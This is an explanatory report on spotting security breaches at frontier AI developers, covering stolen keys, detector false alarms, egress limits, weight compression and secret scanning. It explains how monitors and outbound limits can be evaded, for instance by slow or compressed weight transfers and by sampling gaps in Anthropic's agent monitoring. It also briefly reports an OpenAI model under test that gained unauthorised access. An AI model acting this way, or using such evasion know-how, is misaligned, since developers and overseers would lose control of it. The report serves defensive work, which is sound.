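# Early-warning signals of security compromise at frontier AI developers

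## What counts as a compromise and what counts as a warning

A frontier AI developer is a company, such as OpenAI or Anthropic, that builds AI models at or near the limit of what the technology can do. An early-warning signal is an observation that points to a break-in while there is still time to limit the damage, such as a working password in a file on a public website or a 3 a.m. login from a country where no employee lives. Many such observations have harmless explanations. Telling these from the serious ones starts with being clear about what has happened, because journalists and companies use "breach", "leak" and "hack" for events that differ greatly in seriousness.

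### What there is to steal, and who would want it

A frontier developer's most valuable asset is usually its model weights, the learned numbers that make up a trained model. RAND (2024), a US research organisation, attributed their value to the data, algorithms and enormous amount of computing used to produce them. It cited training costs of $78 million for OpenAI's GPT-4 and nearly $200 million for Google's Gemini Ultra. A thief who copies the weights avoids those costs and needs only computing to run the model and its architecture, the structure of the model before training. RAND put the cost of running a model at less than half a cent for about 750 words, and a thief might be able to infer the architecture from the weights. A thief could also remove the developer's safeguards.

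Besides weights, targets include a developer's training code, research notes, customer data, credentials for its own and its suppliers' systems, and unreleased models. An intruder who can send questions to an unreleased model gets much of the benefit of stealing it without copying anything. Research notes may hold results the company has chosen not to publish. ProtoThema's *No one is safe* (2026) reports that the US National Security Agency warned in December 2026 that undisclosed discoveries by AI companies threatened the security of encryption.

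Theft is easier to detect for some of these assets than for others. A frontier model's weights take up terabytes, and RAND expected that size to make copying easier to notice or prevent. RAND judged the architecture harder to protect because an engineer can memorize it and many more employees need to know it. A monitoring system built to catch very large transfers will miss a few pages of notes on the architecture.

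The possible thieves range from amateurs to states. Criminals mostly want something they can sell, and access to AI models now sells well. Greig (2026), in *AI company Fireworks says hackers stole data, billing info during October breaches*, relayed findings from Google's security researchers on "LLMjacking", the hijacking of a company's paid access to language models. In some incidents the fraudulent charges passed $100,000 in a day, and at some organisations they reached $1 million before anyone cut off the access. States are the harder problem. *AI Security Priorities* (Gekker, Steratore and colleagues, 2026), which draws on interviews and a workshop with leaders in industry and government, describes threats from states that no single company can handle alone. Several of its authors work for firms that sell AI security, which they disclose. A rival company would gain the same shortcut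 as a state. Insiders already have valid logins, so monitoring for outside intruders does not catch them.

### The terms

A credential is anything that proves identity to a computer system, such as a password. An API key is a string of characters that a program sends as a credential with each request, so that it can use a service on its owner's account. A token, in security, is usually a temporary credential that a service issues after a login so that the user doesn't have to type the password at every step. Anyone who copies a valid token may be able to act as that user. (AI engineers also use "token" for the fragments of text that a model processes.) Company notices often call all of these credentials "secrets". A log is a system's record of its own activity, typically the time, account, network address and action.

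Exposure means that outsiders can reach a secret or a document, whether or not anyone has done so. Compromise means that someone or something has gained access to a company's systems, accounts or data without permission. The definition includes "something" because in one case in July 2026 the intruder was OpenAI's own model, which was being tested at the time. Exfiltration means copying data out of a company's systems without permission.

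An indicator is an observation that makes a compromise more likely than it was before. Put exactly, an observation O is an indicator of a compromise C when

P(O | C) > P(O | no C),

that is, when O turns up more often with an intruder present than without one. The ratio of the two probabilities measures how strong the indicator is. Suppose that a login from a new country occurs in half of all weeks with an intruder and in 5% of weeks without one. The ratio is then 10, and the observation multiplies the odds of a compromise by ten. Whether the resulting odds are high depends on where they started.

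### One key, three situations

In a hypothetical case, an engineer publishes a script on a public code site, forgetting that it contains an API key. The key gives access to one storage folder of model test results.

The key is exposed from nine o'clock. If the company notices at noon and cancels it, and the logs show no requests with that key except the engineer's own, this was an exposure but not a compromise. That conclusion is only as reliable as the logs, and a company that doesn't record requests to the folder cannot tell this case from the next one.

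Suppose instead that a stranger's program finds the key at half past nine and sends a single request to see whether it works. This is a compromise because someone has accessed the account without permission, although the stranger has learned only that the key works. The stranger might never come back, or might sell the key. If the key also worked for a paid AI model, the stranger could run up a very large bill without taking any of the company's files.

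Exfiltration starts when the stranger downloads the test results. Even then, the company has not lost the weights, because this key never gave access to the folder where they are stored.

Exfiltration also doesn't require the earlier steps. An employee who uses a valid login to copy the same folder to a home computer exfiltrates data, even if no key was ever publicly exposed.

Two real cases closely resemble the invented one. Wiz, a cloud security firm owned by Google, traced two keys stolen from platforms for AI developers, and Infobae's *Una ola de ciberataques afecta a plataformas de inteligencia artificial* (2026) gives the timeline. In both cases, the first unauthorised activity was a single request within 30 minutes of the theft. It came from a home internet address that tested keys from several organisations at once. One key then received between 14 and 120 calls a day, which Wiz read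 as checks that it still worked. Starting on the fourth day, it received about 800,000 calls in 30 hours. The other key surfaced after seven days in what looked like a resale pool, and a single address made about 1.7 million calls with it in 13 hours. At list prices, the two cases together cost more than $100,000. Because the first odd request came days before the heavy use, a company that noticed it could have cancelled the key at almost no cost.

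Exfiltration can also lead to further compromises when the copied data contain credentials. Network Security Magazine's *Cursor Says Stolen Fireworks AI Key Led to Trojanized Claude Code Extension Incident* gives an example. Cursor, which makes a programming tool, had given a key to Fireworks AI, which hosts and runs AI models for other businesses. An attacker obtained the key from Fireworks and copied records of coding sessions from a shared storage area. Some of those records contained unredacted credentials that gave access to other tools Cursor used. On 29 October 2026, the attacker used a stolen internal credential to plant a tampered software extension in Cursor's marketplace, where it stayed for about 11 hours.

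The same incident at Fireworks affected other customers, whose statements show that the word "breach" can cover different things. Uber described a compromise, saying that an attacker had used the vendor's credentials to read driver's licence data, as *Fireworks AI Breach* (David, 2026) reports. Notion, which makes workplace software, said that the exposed data included transcripts of AI chats, and that wording alone establishes only that the data was exposed.

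### Where the signs appear

The table sorts indicators by the place where someone sees them. "Theft" here means exfiltration.

| Place | Typical indicator | When it appears | Possible harmless cause |
|---|---|---|---|
| Public code | A key or password in a published file | Before | The key is expired or a dummy |
| Criminal markets | Logins for sale; company data for sale | Before (logins); after (data) | The seller has old or invented goods |
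| The company's own logs | A test request from an odd address; an unusually large transfer | Before (test request); during (transfer) | An employee is travelling, or a new program is running |
| Planted decoys | Someone uses a fake key | Before or during | A colleague or the company's own scanner found it |
| Reports from outsiders | A researcher reports a hole; a supplier reports its own break-in | Before, during or after | The report is mistaken or exaggerated |
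| Documents or models surfacing elsewhere | An internal file on a public site | After | Someone shared it with permission, or it is an old leak |

The earlier a warning sign appears, the less certain it usually is. An exposed key can give the longest notice, but it is weak evidence that anyone has broken in. An internal document on a public site is much stronger evidence, but it appears too late to stop the copying. Decoys are attractive because they avoid some of this trade-off. Nobody has a legitimate reason to use a fake key, so its use is good evidence of a compromise even when it comes early.

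Late signs can also mislead. In September 2026 a seller offered code from Mistral, a French AI developer. *Mistral denies a fresh security breach* (Amir, 2026) reports that the code looked much like material leaked in May and that the company denied a new breach. If the code does match the May material, the offer was evidence only of that earlier incident.

Reports from outsiders are hard to classify because so much depends on who finds the problem. In that month's headline case, friendly researchers got into an OpenAI code repository with the help of Anthropic's model Claude (Deutscher, 2026, *Cybersecurity researchers gain access to OpenAI's GitHub repository using Claude*). In October, after an alert from Wiz, the hosting company Northflank told its customers to assume that intruders had all the passwords and keys stored in their configuration settings. Infobae adds that some customers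 later reported unauthorised use of their AI keys.

### The public record on stolen weights

The *International AI Safety Report 2026*, a review of the science by more than 100 experts, reported no confirmed, publicly documented instances of model weight theft as of December 2025 (Bengio, Clare et al., 2026). It also noted other breaches at leading AI companies, including an infiltration of Microsoft's email systems. RAND had earlier counted at least one case, and arguably two, in which one of the most capable models of its time leaked permanently. The two statements are compatible because someone with permission to hold the files can leak them without a break-in.

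One incident since then comes close to the theft that worries governments. Fireworks disclosed in early October 2026 that someone had used its internal credentials to get into customer accounts. On 9 November it said that the intrusion had affected "secrets, datasets and incomplete models" for a limited set of accounts, according to Claims Journal's *Nvidia-Backed Fireworks AI Notifies Customers of Its Second Hack in Weeks* (2026). Inc. Russia's summary of that statement lists model weights among the compromised data. The company has therefore acknowledged that intruders reached model files, but "affected" does not necessarily mean "copied". Fireworks is also a hosting company, not a frontier developer, and much of its business is running models whose weights are already public.

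How reassuring it is that no weight theft has been confirmed at a frontier developer depends on d, the probability that a theft, if one had happened, would by now be public and confirmed. If no theft happened, there would certainly be no confirmed case (leaving aside false confirmations), so the lack of one multiplies the odds that a theft occurred by 1 − d. For a theft to be confirmed, the company must notice the intrusion, work out that the intruder took weights, and say so in public. If each step is given an even chance, purely for illustration, d is one in eight, and a person who initially put the probability of a theft at 50% would lower it only to about 47%. With d at 90%, the same person would lower it to about 9%.

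The first reason to think d is low is that compromises are hard to notice. The attacker in Uber's case used valid credentials, and Uber said its alerts never fired. *"Black October" for AI Developer Platforms* (Read and McCarthy, 2026) lists an incident that ran from 4 to 20 October 2026 at Nvidia's Brev, a platform for AI developers.

Working out what the intruder took is no easier. "No evidence" in an early notice often means that the investigation has not yet reached that question. Fireworks at first said it had found no evidence of access to models, training data or queries. Infobae was still reporting that position on 7 November, two days before the company's new statement.

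Investigators may not be available. Sygnia, an Israeli firm that investigates intrusions, turned away as many victims on 29 October 2026 as in the whole first half of the year, its chief executive told Reuters for a survey published in The Business Times as *Overwhelmed cyber firms turn away hack victims as AI-powered attacks surge*. Disclosure then lags behind discovery. Mint's *AI hacks are coming thick and fast and overwhelming the internet* quotes Steven Adair, president of the security firm Volexity, as expecting a "massive number of compromise disclosures in the coming weeks and months".

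Whether a theft becomes visible also depends on who the thief is. A criminal who wants a ransom has to contact the victim, and one who wants a buyer has to advertise, but an intelligence service has good reason to use the stolen model secretly. The absence of a ransom demand or an offer for sale is therefore fair evidence against this kind of criminal theft but poor evidence against theft by a state, and defences are weakest against state espionage. ProtoThema, citing the Financial Times, reports that security assessments rated OpenAI and Anthropic at or slightly below level three on RAND's five-level scale. That rating suggests that they can withstand conventional attacks but remain vulnerable to the most capable states.

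The best counterargument is that model weights take up terabytes, which are hard to move unnoticed. A developer that closely monitors its outgoing traffic should therefore have a better chance of detecting a theft of weights than a theft of almost anything else it holds. This advantage shrinks if the thief transfers the weights slowly.

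## What calculation shows about false alarms and the time a theft takes

A developer's systems record millions of logins, file reads and network connections, nearly all of them from employees and programs doing their jobs. The odds that any one of these events is part of a compromise are therefore usually tiny. An indicator multiplies those odds, but they can start so low that an alert is still probably a false alarm. If the thief wants the model weights, the time the company has to act on an alert depends on the size of the files divided by the speed of the connection.

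### Why most alerts are false

Write M for a malicious event and A for an alert. Bayes' rule gives the probability that an event is malicious once it has set off an alert:

P(M | A) = P(M) × P(A | M) / [P(M) × P(A | M) + P(not M) × P(A | not M)]

P(M) is the base rate, the share of all events that are malicious. P(A | M) is the detection rate, and P(A | not M) is the false-alarm rate, the share of harmless events that trigger an alert. The formula divides the number of alerts triggered by malicious events by the number of all alerts.

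Suppose a company logs a million events a day, of which 10 are malicious, and its detector flags 99% of the malicious events and 0.1% of the harmless ones. Each day it raises about 10 real alerts and about 1,000 false ones, so an analyst who opens an alert at random has about a 1% chance of finding a malicious event. The detector is still informative, because an alert raises the probability that an event is malicious almost a thousandfold, from 1 in 100,000 to about 1 in 100.

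Most people who hear that a detector catches 99% of intrusions greatly overestimate the share of its alarms that are real, a mistake statisticians call the base-rate fallacy. Axelsson (2000), in *The Base-Rate Fallacy and the Difficulty of Intrusion Detection*, applied the idea to computer security. He imagined a small site with two intrusions a day among 100,000 events. Even a detector that caught every intrusion would need a false-alarm rate of 1 in 100,000 for two-thirds of its alarms to be real. Cutting the detection rate to 70% lowers that share only to 58%, but raising the false-alarm rate to 1 in 1,000 lowers it to about 2%, even with perfect detection. Axelsson concluded that false alarms are the limiting factor in such a system's performance.

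He then compared the requirement with published tests. Several systems had false-alarm rates ten to a thousand times too high. The worst were anomaly detectors, which flag whatever is unusual for a user or machine. Signature detectors, which look for known patterns of attack, came close to the requirement, but in the largest test their detection rates fell sharply on new attacks. The products in those tests are more than 25 years old, so the scores are weak evidence about current products. The choice between too many false alarms and missed new attacks is still relevant to a frontier developer, because the most capable states can devise new attacks, and signatures are weakest against those.

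Any single event that raises no alert is almost certainly harmless, as Axelsson also showed. But the detector in the example above misses 1% of the 10 malicious events each day, an average of one every ten days.

### Adding a second signal

Suppose the detector above flags unfamiliar network addresses, and the company adds a second that flags unusually large reads of data. The second detector flags 90% of malicious events and 0.1% of harmless ones. Suppose also that the two are independent among harmless events and among malicious ones, meaning that within each group, an alert from one detector doesn't change the probability of an alert from the other.

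About 9 of the 10 real alerts from the address detector also set off the volume detector, as does about one of the 1,000 false alerts. An event that sets off both is therefore malicious with a probability of about 90%, and the analysts have 10 cases a day to read instead of 1,000. But a company that investigates only events that set off both misses about one malicious event a day, up from one every ten days.

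The benefit of combining the detectors depends almost entirely on their false alerts being independent, and in real systems they often are not. A software release can make hundreds of servers connect from new addresses and read large files within the same hour. If 1% of the address detector's false alerts have a cause that also sets off the volume detector, the number of false alerts that pass both tests rises from one a day to about 11, and the probability that a double alert is real drops from 90% to 45%. If the share is 10%, the probability is 8%. If every false alert has a shared cause, the probability returns to about 1%.

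Security tests are hard to tell from attacks because the testers imitate intruders on purpose. Every detector that works should react to both, so agreement between detectors can't distinguish them. Analysts can use a calendar of tests and releases to tell them apart, but if they dismiss every alert that coincides with a scheduled event, a real intruder could go unnoticed by attacking during one.

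Several detectors can also go silent for the same reason. ai.rud.is' *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (2026), a security blog's reading of that report, describes a case that lasted from May 2025 to April 2026. One setting had switched off both the filters that block dangerous biology requests in traffic from Anthropic's outside contractors and the log of what those filters would have flagged. No intruder was involved, but an intruder who stops a machine from logging leaves every detector that depends on those logs without data.

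### Catching more, and waking people for nothing

Most detectors produce a score and send an alert when it reaches a threshold that someone has set. Lowering the threshold catches more intrusions but raises more false alarms. Suppose that in the million-event example a lower threshold raises detection from 99% to 99.9% and the false-alarm rate from 0.1% to 1%. The company would get 9,000 more false alerts a day and catch one more malicious event every 11 days, which is about 100,000 more false alerts for each extra catch. A higher threshold might catch 70% of malicious events with a false-alarm rate of 1 in 100,000. The company would then get 7 real alerts and 10 false ones a day, which a small team can handle, but it would miss 3 malicious events a day.

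Neither setting is right in general. If an hour's head start on an intruder saves millions of dollars, even an alert with a 1% chance of being real is worth 15 minutes of an analyst's time. But a thousand such alerts take 250 hours to check, or about 31 eight-hour shifts. *Intrusion-Detection Policies for IT Security Breaches* describes the same problem, in which acting on every signal is costly and ignoring the signals makes the detector useless. The paper analyses "waiting-time" policies as a solution. If a theft is under way, though, the copying continues while the company waits.

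A common middle ground is to wake someone only for the strongest signals and leave the rest for the morning. The best candidates are signals that almost never fire by mistake, even if they miss a lot. In the example, if a detector caught only 10% of malicious events but flagged just one harmless event in 100 million, 99% of its alerts would be real. Decoy credentials are attractive because they produce so few false alarms.

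Repeated false alarms can also make people stop trusting an alarm. In 2000, Axelsson knew of no experiments on this in intrusion detection, so he drew on studies of operators in power stations, paper mills and ships. He thought these suggested that most operators would have lost faith in an alarm that was wrong half the time. In the example, the detector's alarms are wrong 99% of the time. He also cited a 1948 source for the old advice that an attacker should tackle an alarm system during working hours, when the staff are used to false alarms.

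Anthropic's *Risk Report* of February 2026 provides some more recent evidence, though it concerns monitoring the company's own coding agents, AI programs that write and run code, rather than intruders. Before an agent runs certain commands, an employee usually has to approve them. Anthropic judged this review weak even against simple attempts to make a command look relevant. The likely reason, it wrote, was that users are not very cautious because the overwhelming majority of reviews turn up nothing malicious. Most users also let the agents' code changes and simple commands through automatically. This is the company's explanation of its own experience, without measured error rates, but it matches what Axelsson expected. Real alerts do get dismissed, as happened at one laboratory between May and July 2026.

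The same report describes how Anthropic cut its alerts down to a number people could read. A supervising model flagged about 10,000 cases a week. Another model removed common false positives, software summarised the rest, and a researcher read the summaries and about 20 full transcripts. The supervising model had caught between 91% and 100% of the bad behaviour in four sets of test cases, the smallest of which had only five. Anthropic had not put the filtering model through the same tests. This gap matters because a case has to get through every stage before anyone reads it. If the filter wrongly discarded half of the genuine cases, the whole process would catch at most half of them, however good the supervising model was.

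Checking only a sample of the traffic also reduces the number of cases to review. According to ai.rud.is, by August about 50 cases a week reached manual review, and the monitor checked only 0.2% of one category of internal traffic. If it picks requests at random at that rate, it has an 82% chance of checking none of an attacker's 100 requests, however accurate it is.

### How long a copy takes

Stealing weights differs from most intrusions in that it has a minimum duration:

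time = size ÷ permitted outbound rate

File sizes are usually given in bytes and network speeds in bits. A byte is eight bits, so one terabyte is 8 trillion bits. Copying it takes 8,000 seconds, or about 2.2 hours, at 1 gigabit (a billion bits) per second, and about 9 days at 10 megabits per second, a hundredth of that speed. Some models are larger. *Aggressive Compression Enables LLM Weight Theft* (Brown, Rivera and colleagues, 2026) assumes 3.6 terabytes for a model like GPT-4, which a thief could copy in 8 hours at the faster rate or 33 days at the slower one.

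This is the argument for outbound limits, or egress controls. Anthropic described its own in *Activating AI Safety Level 3 Protections* (2025), a report on the security standard it had adopted for its strongest models. The limits restrict the flow of data out of the environments that hold the weights. Unusual bandwidth use serves as the alert, and security systems can then block the traffic. Anthropic called the limits "preliminary" and expected to reach rates low enough that stealing the weights undetected would be very difficult, even for an intruder already deep in its systems.

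The company also reported that setting a limit helped it detect and respond to incidents, because it had to find out which data leaves its systems and how. This fits the false-alarm calculation, since a company that knows its legitimate transfers is less likely to mistake them for theft.

A company cannot set its limit on outgoing traffic below what the business needs. Its servers have to send answers to customers, and its researchers move large files between data centres. A thief can use the gap between normal traffic and the limit. If the limit is 1 gigabit per second and normal traffic is 600 megabits, a thief can use the other 400 without slowing anyone down, and can take one terabyte in about five and a half hours. Using more than that would disrupt the service, and people would notice. A thief who uses much less stays closer to the ordinary ups and downs of traffic but needs more time.

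Outsiders cannot do this division for Anthropic because neither the 2025 report nor the February 2026 one gives a rate. The August 2026 report still lists the limits among ten security controls. According to ai.rud.is, Anthropic redacted caveats on six of the ten without identifying which. The next step is to cut the connection altogether for some systems. In an October 2026 update to its *Frontier Safety Roadmap*, Anthropic said it planned to run inference systems, which generate a model's answers, in isolated environments in the near future.

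None of this slows down an insider who carries the weights out on a drive.

### What compression does to the time

The division above assumes that the thief copies the weights at full size. Brown and colleagues examined how far the weights can be compressed. Companies already compress models to run them more cheaply, but the compressed model has to work immediately. A thief can compress the weights much further and repair the damage later with some retraining, which costs far less than training a model from scratch. Brown and colleagues estimate that the weights could be made 16 to 100 times smaller, enough to shorten a theft from months to days. With a sixteenfold reduction, the terabyte that took 9 days at 10 megabits per second takes about 14 hours. For the theft to take 9 days again, the company would have to lower its limit to a sixteenth.

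The experiments support the low end of that range better than the high end. A model with 1.5 billion parameters scored 56.5% on a standard test of general knowledge before compression, and 54.9% after being shrunk to roughly a fourteenth of its size and retrained. A model with 7 billion parameters fell from 70.5% to 48.5% at about a tenth of its size, though it got much less retraining. Larger models may be easier to compress, but the evidence for that is how closely their restored weights match the originals. The experiments did not include full tests of what the largest models could still do. A frontier developer would be unwise to rely on the full size of its weights for protection, but it has no firm figure for how far a thief could shrink them.

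How much compression helps a thief by shortening the copying time depends on how good the monitoring is. Brown and colleagues assume that the defender has the same chance p of noticing the theft each day, so a thief who needs T days succeeds with probability (1 − p)^T. They set p at 0.1%. The thief then succeeds 89% of the time if copying takes 120 days and 99.6% of the time if it takes 4, so compression hardly matters because the theft would probably have succeeded anyway. With p at 5%, the same change raises the thief's chances from 0.2% to 81%. Compression therefore does the most harm where a company has good monitoring and relies on having months to use it. In practice, as the paper acknowledges, p is unlikely to stay fixed, because a more active thief is easier to spot.

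The team tested three defences:

- Extra training made a model harder to compress, but only by 3 to 10%. In the example above, that turns 14 hours into about 15.
- A "moving target" scheme keeps changing the weights without changing the model's behaviour, so that pieces stolen at different times don't fit together. The team found a way to undo this for a single layer of a model. Recovering a whole model looked much harder.
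- A forensic watermark, a hidden pattern in the weights, records when and where a given copy was made. It survived a short period of further training with its message intact. The team did not test it against a thief who tries to remove it.

Brown and colleagues favour the watermark because it is cheap and effective. But it provides a late warning, since it works only once the stolen weights turn up and the developer can examine them.

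The paper also discusses upload limits, without testing them, and mentions research on checking that a model's outputs really come from the model, which makes it harder to hide stolen data in ordinary answers. Anthropic has built a prototype of such a check. While developing it, the company began cryptographically signing its internal traffic of model outputs. By October 2026 the signing had caught one extremely rare and harmless glitch, which was a false alarm as far as theft is concerned, but very few detectors produce so few false alarms.

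### Traces a theft might leave in the logs

A company that has bought itself some days still needs to know what to look for. Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *LLM-enabled Applications Require System-Level Threat Monitoring*, propose a list of traces for each of 14 kinds of threat. For the theft of a model in use, it includes:

- downloads from the model registry, the store that holds finished models, that are much larger than routine requests for information about them
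- unusual promotions of a test model to live use, which can put a version in place that is easier to steal
- a jump in outbound traffic that coincides with privileged access to model files or logs
- bursts of queries from one customer, long runs of nearly identical questions and unusually uniform answers, all possible signs that someone is training an imitation on the model's output
- many slightly varied requests that seem designed to measure response times, which can reveal something about the model's architecture

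Brown and colleagues add that compressing weights on the victim's machines could leave a trace, because it takes computing power and storage. The company might notice this, although a patient thief could compress the weights in small pieces.

Zhang and colleagues offer these as proposals and do not report how often each trace appears with or without a thief. Matching outbound traffic to privileged access is a sound idea because it combines two signals. But the launch of a new model produces the first three items on the list, because engineers download the weights, promote the model to live use and send large files to other data centres in the same week. A record of who had permission helps to distinguish a launch from a theft. At Anthropic, an employee who wants access to the weights must give a reason and get a second person's approval, and the permission expires. A large download that matches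 no approval is therefore far more suspicious than a large download alone.

### The missing base rate

All the probabilities above depend on the base rate, the number of malicious events per million, which is known only in the example. Axelsson admitted that his own base rate was subjective. The table keeps the detectors from the example and changes only the base rate.

| Malicious events a day | Address alert alone is real | Both alerts, independent | Both alerts, 1% of false alerts with a shared cause |
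|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 1% | 90% | 45% |
| 1 | 0.1% | 47% | 7% |
| 1 every ten days | 0.01% | 8% | 0.8% |

A pair of signals that justifies waking the head of security under the top row's assumptions is probably a false alarm under the bottom row's. One malicious event every ten days may still be too high an estimate for a well-defended system that holds model weights. The count also depends on what the company calls an event, since one intrusion can produce one log line or thousands.

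A company can measure its false-alarm rate by counting the alerts that turn out to be harmless. To measure the base rate, it would have to count every intrusion, including those nobody noticed. It can try to estimate the total from its detection rate in tests. If it caught three intruders in a year and catches half of the attacks in its tests, there were probably about six. But the tests include only attacks that the testers thought of. When an intruder uses a new method, the true detection rate falls but the test results don't change, so the estimate is too low. The error is likely to be largest for intrusions by the most capable states.

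## Scans of public code for exposed keys and passwords

Secret scanning is the automatic search of code and other files for credentials left in them. Outsiders can't read a developer's logs, but they can search the code its employees have published online. Companies scan their own code, security firms and academics scan other people's, and attackers can use the same free software.

### How a scan works

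Most scans start with GitHub, the largest site for storing and sharing code. A project's repository there keeps both the current files and their earlier versions, and each saved change is called a commit. If an engineer deletes a key from a script, the key remains in the commit history, so a scanner has to read the full history to find it.

Keys can also remain in less obvious places. A fork, which is a copy of a public repository under another account, may remain partly readable after its owner deletes it. Workflow logs, the records of automatic builds and tests, may contain a key that a program printed. Employees also publish code from personal accounts that the company doesn't control. To find those accounts, Wiz's *Exposure Report* of November 2025 started with the public members of each company's GitHub page. It added followers, code contributors, accounts with the company's name in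 their profile, and matching accounts on other sites for programmers. It then checked which of these people belonged to the company.

Some exposed keys never appear in a repository. *Keys on Doormats* (Demir, Vekaria and colleagues, 2026) searched about 10 million websites as a browser loads them. Most of the working keys it found were in JavaScript, the programming language of web pages, and 62% of those were in files generated by build software. The software had copied the keys from companies' private settings into the public pages, so a scan of the source code would have missed them.

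Once it has the files, the scanner searches them for known formats. Amazon's cloud service, for example, issues key identifiers that start with AKIA. *How Bad Can It Git?* (Meli, McNiece and Reaves, 2019), the first large study of leaks on GitHub, used the pattern AKIA[0-9A-Z]{16}, which matches AKIA followed by 16 capitals or digits. Only about one in 1.7 million random strings of capitals and digits starts with AKIA, so a match is rarely a coincidence. But it can be a dummy key, such as AKIAXXXEXAMPLEKEYXXX in a manual. The study therefore excluded strings that contained common English words of five letters or more, or runs such as AAAA and ABCD.

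Passwords and many keys have no fixed format, so scanners also look for strings that seem random. The usual measure is Shannon entropy:

H = −Σ pᵢ log₂ pᵢ

Here pᵢ is the share of the string that consists of the i-th character. Sixteen copies of the letter A give 0 bits per character, and sixteen different characters give 4. Because the formula ignores the order of the characters, ordinary words can score as high as a key. *A Comparative Study of Software Secrets Reporting by Secret Detection Tools* (Basak, Cox and colleagues, 2023) compares "ThisIsAReallyLongString" with a random 47-character string. The first scores about 4.1 bits per character, practically the same as the second. Many scanners also look for words like "token" or "password" near the string.

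Finally, the scanner tests whether the key works by sending the service a request that needs a valid key but changes nothing. For Amazon's keys, this request returns the number of the account the key belongs to. If the service returns a success code, the key is live. The response doesn't show what else the key gives access to.

### The limit on testing a stranger's key

Testing a stranger's key is a small security compromise even if the test is harmless, and it may look identical to a thief's first test in the owner's logs.

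Meli and colleagues collected more than 200,000 leaked credentials but chose not to test any, because a request might cost the owner money or use up a quota, and the reply might contain private information. Seven years later, Demir and colleagues tested keys for 14 services. They first read the code of each test to make sure it was harmless, and they recorded only whether the service accepted the key. With 119 working GitHub tokens, they went further and listed the 9,720 repositories the tokens could reach, 4,270 of which were private. Listing repositories reveals far more about the possible damage than checking whether a key works, but it also intrudes further into other people's accounts.

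In the United States, the relevant law is the Computer Fraud and Abuse Act, which covers several kinds of unauthorised access and allows both prosecutions and private lawsuits. The Department of Justice (2022) announced that prosecutors should not charge good-faith security research, which it defined as access solely to test, investigate or correct a security flaw, in a manner designed to avoid harm. This policy offers limited protection. It does not affect civil claims, according to a commentary on Mondaq, and the department has since archived the announcement with a warning that it may be outdated. A researcher who stops after one harmless request has a reasonable case for good faith, but the case is much weaker if they download files as proof.

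A company that finds its own key in public code can test it, look up its permissions and read the logs of everything anyone did with it.

### How often scanners are right

Recall and precision measure a scanner's accuracy. Recall is the share of real secrets that it finds, and precision is the share of its alerts that identify real secrets.

Measuring either requires a set of files in which someone has already marked the secrets. *SecretBench* (2023) provides 97,479 candidate strings from 818 public repositories. Two people labelled them by hand and judged 15,084 to be real secrets. Basak and colleagues ran nine scanners on these repositories. The table shows results for six of the scanners. A secret counts as found if the scanner reported it anywhere in the repository.

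| Scanner | Precision | Recall |
|---|---|---|
| GitHub's built-in scanner | 75% | 36% |
| Gitleaks | 46% | 88% |
| A commercial product whose maker asked not to be named | 25% | 48% |
| ggshield, from GitGuardian | 19% | 46% |
| TruffleHog | 6% | 52% |
| SpectralOps | 1% | 67% |

The other three scanners had a precision of 5% or less and a recall below 40%. No scanner did well on both measures. Three out of four alerts from GitHub's scanner were correct, but it missed almost two-thirds of the secrets. SpectralOps found two-thirds of the secrets but raised 1.5 million alerts. The scanners also found different secrets, so running two catches more than running either alone.

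These figures have errors in both directions. *SecretBench* was built with 761 search patterns, so it leaves out any secret those patterns could not match, and real recall may be lower. Basak and colleagues also counted every alert that matched nothing in the benchmark as false, even if it flagged a real secret the benchmark had missed, so real precision may be higher. The scanners are more than three years old.

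More recent tests still find many false alarms. In ten popular repositories, *Argus* (2025) counted 635 false positives from Gitleaks and 370 from TruffleHog. *Boundary-Mutation Testing for Pattern-Based Secret Detection* (2026) reports a scan of nearly 300,000 lines from four open-source projects, in which one scanner raised ten alerts, all false. Six of them pointed to the same template for a database address in the documentation. The scanners' ranking on this real code was the reverse of their ranking on artificial test code, which is a reason to distrust published rankings of scanners. *From Data Leak to Secret Misses* (2026) calls for a re-evaluation of detectors based on machine learning because of data leakage, the overlap between the examples used to train a model and those used to test it.

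A live test removes most false alarms. Demir and colleagues started with about 2 million candidates, and only 1,748 (0.09%) worked. Nearly all the rest came from one loose pattern for GitHub tokens, which matches any 40-character string of the digits and letters that computers use for identifiers. Candidates with a distinctive format worked much more often, including 181 of 1,037 for OpenAI and 186 of 219 for the messaging service Telegram.

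Live tests cannot confirm many credentials, however, because some, such as a password for a company's internal database, have no service that a scanner can query. GitGuardian's *The State of Secrets Sprawl 2026* (2026) estimates that a company that fixes only the keys it can confirm will ignore 46% of its critical ones. The exact figure deserves some caution because GitGuardian sells a product that ranks secrets by risk, and its own risk score determines which ones count as critical.

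### Exposed keys at leading AI companies

In the best-known scan of AI developers, Wiz examined the Forbes AI 50, a list of prominent private AI companies, leaving out the few with no presence on GitHub. Of the remaining companies, 65% (about 30) had leaked at least one verified secret.

The list includes Anthropic but excludes Google and Meta, two of the largest developers, because they aren't private companies. Wiz named only two of the companies with leaks: LangChain, which makes tools for building AI applications, and ElevenLabs, which makes tools for creating artificial voices. Readers can't tell whether any frontier developer was among the 65%.

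The most serious find was a token for Hugging Face, a site where companies store and share models. It was in a deleted fork and gave access to about 1,000 private models belonging to a company that Wiz did not name. Anyone with that token might have been able to copy the models' weights. Wiz also found keys belonging to the same company's employees that exposed the training data of many private models. Wiz did not report that anyone had misused them.

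One company with no public repositories and only 14 members on GitHub had still leaked a secret, presumably through an employee's own account. Another had 60 public repositories, 28 members and no leak that Wiz could find. Wiz attributes this to good secrets management, which may be right, but the scan could also have missed a leak.

Almost half of Wiz's notices (Wiz did not publish the total) either failed to reach the company or got no response. Many of the companies had no official channel for such reports. This is a serious defect in a warning system, because even a free, accurate alert is useless if nobody reads it.

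Wiz has a commercial interest in the result because it sells secret detection, which it advertises in *Secrets Found. Owners Identified. Issues Fixed* (Sukonik and Ghalleb, 2025). It counted only verified secrets, which limits how far it could exaggerate. But in the 65% figure, a company that leaked one trivial key counts the same as one that exposed a thousand models, and Wiz did not release the data needed to tell them apart.

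### The larger counts

GitGuardian, which scans all public commits on GitHub, found 28.65 million new secrets in 2025, 34% more than in 2024. Of these, 1,275,105 were for AI services, an increase of 81%. Most of these AI-service secrets probably belong to customers of AI companies, not the companies themselves. A shop that publishes its OpenAI key exposes its own account and bill, but doesn't make OpenAI's model weights less safe. The 181 working OpenAI keys that Demir and colleagues found on websites are also customer keys.

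The 28.65 million total includes secrets that may not work, because GitGuardian counts matches in formats it considers reliable without testing them. It did test the secrets found in one group, configuration files that connect AI models to outside tools, and 2,117 of 24,008 (8.8%) worked.

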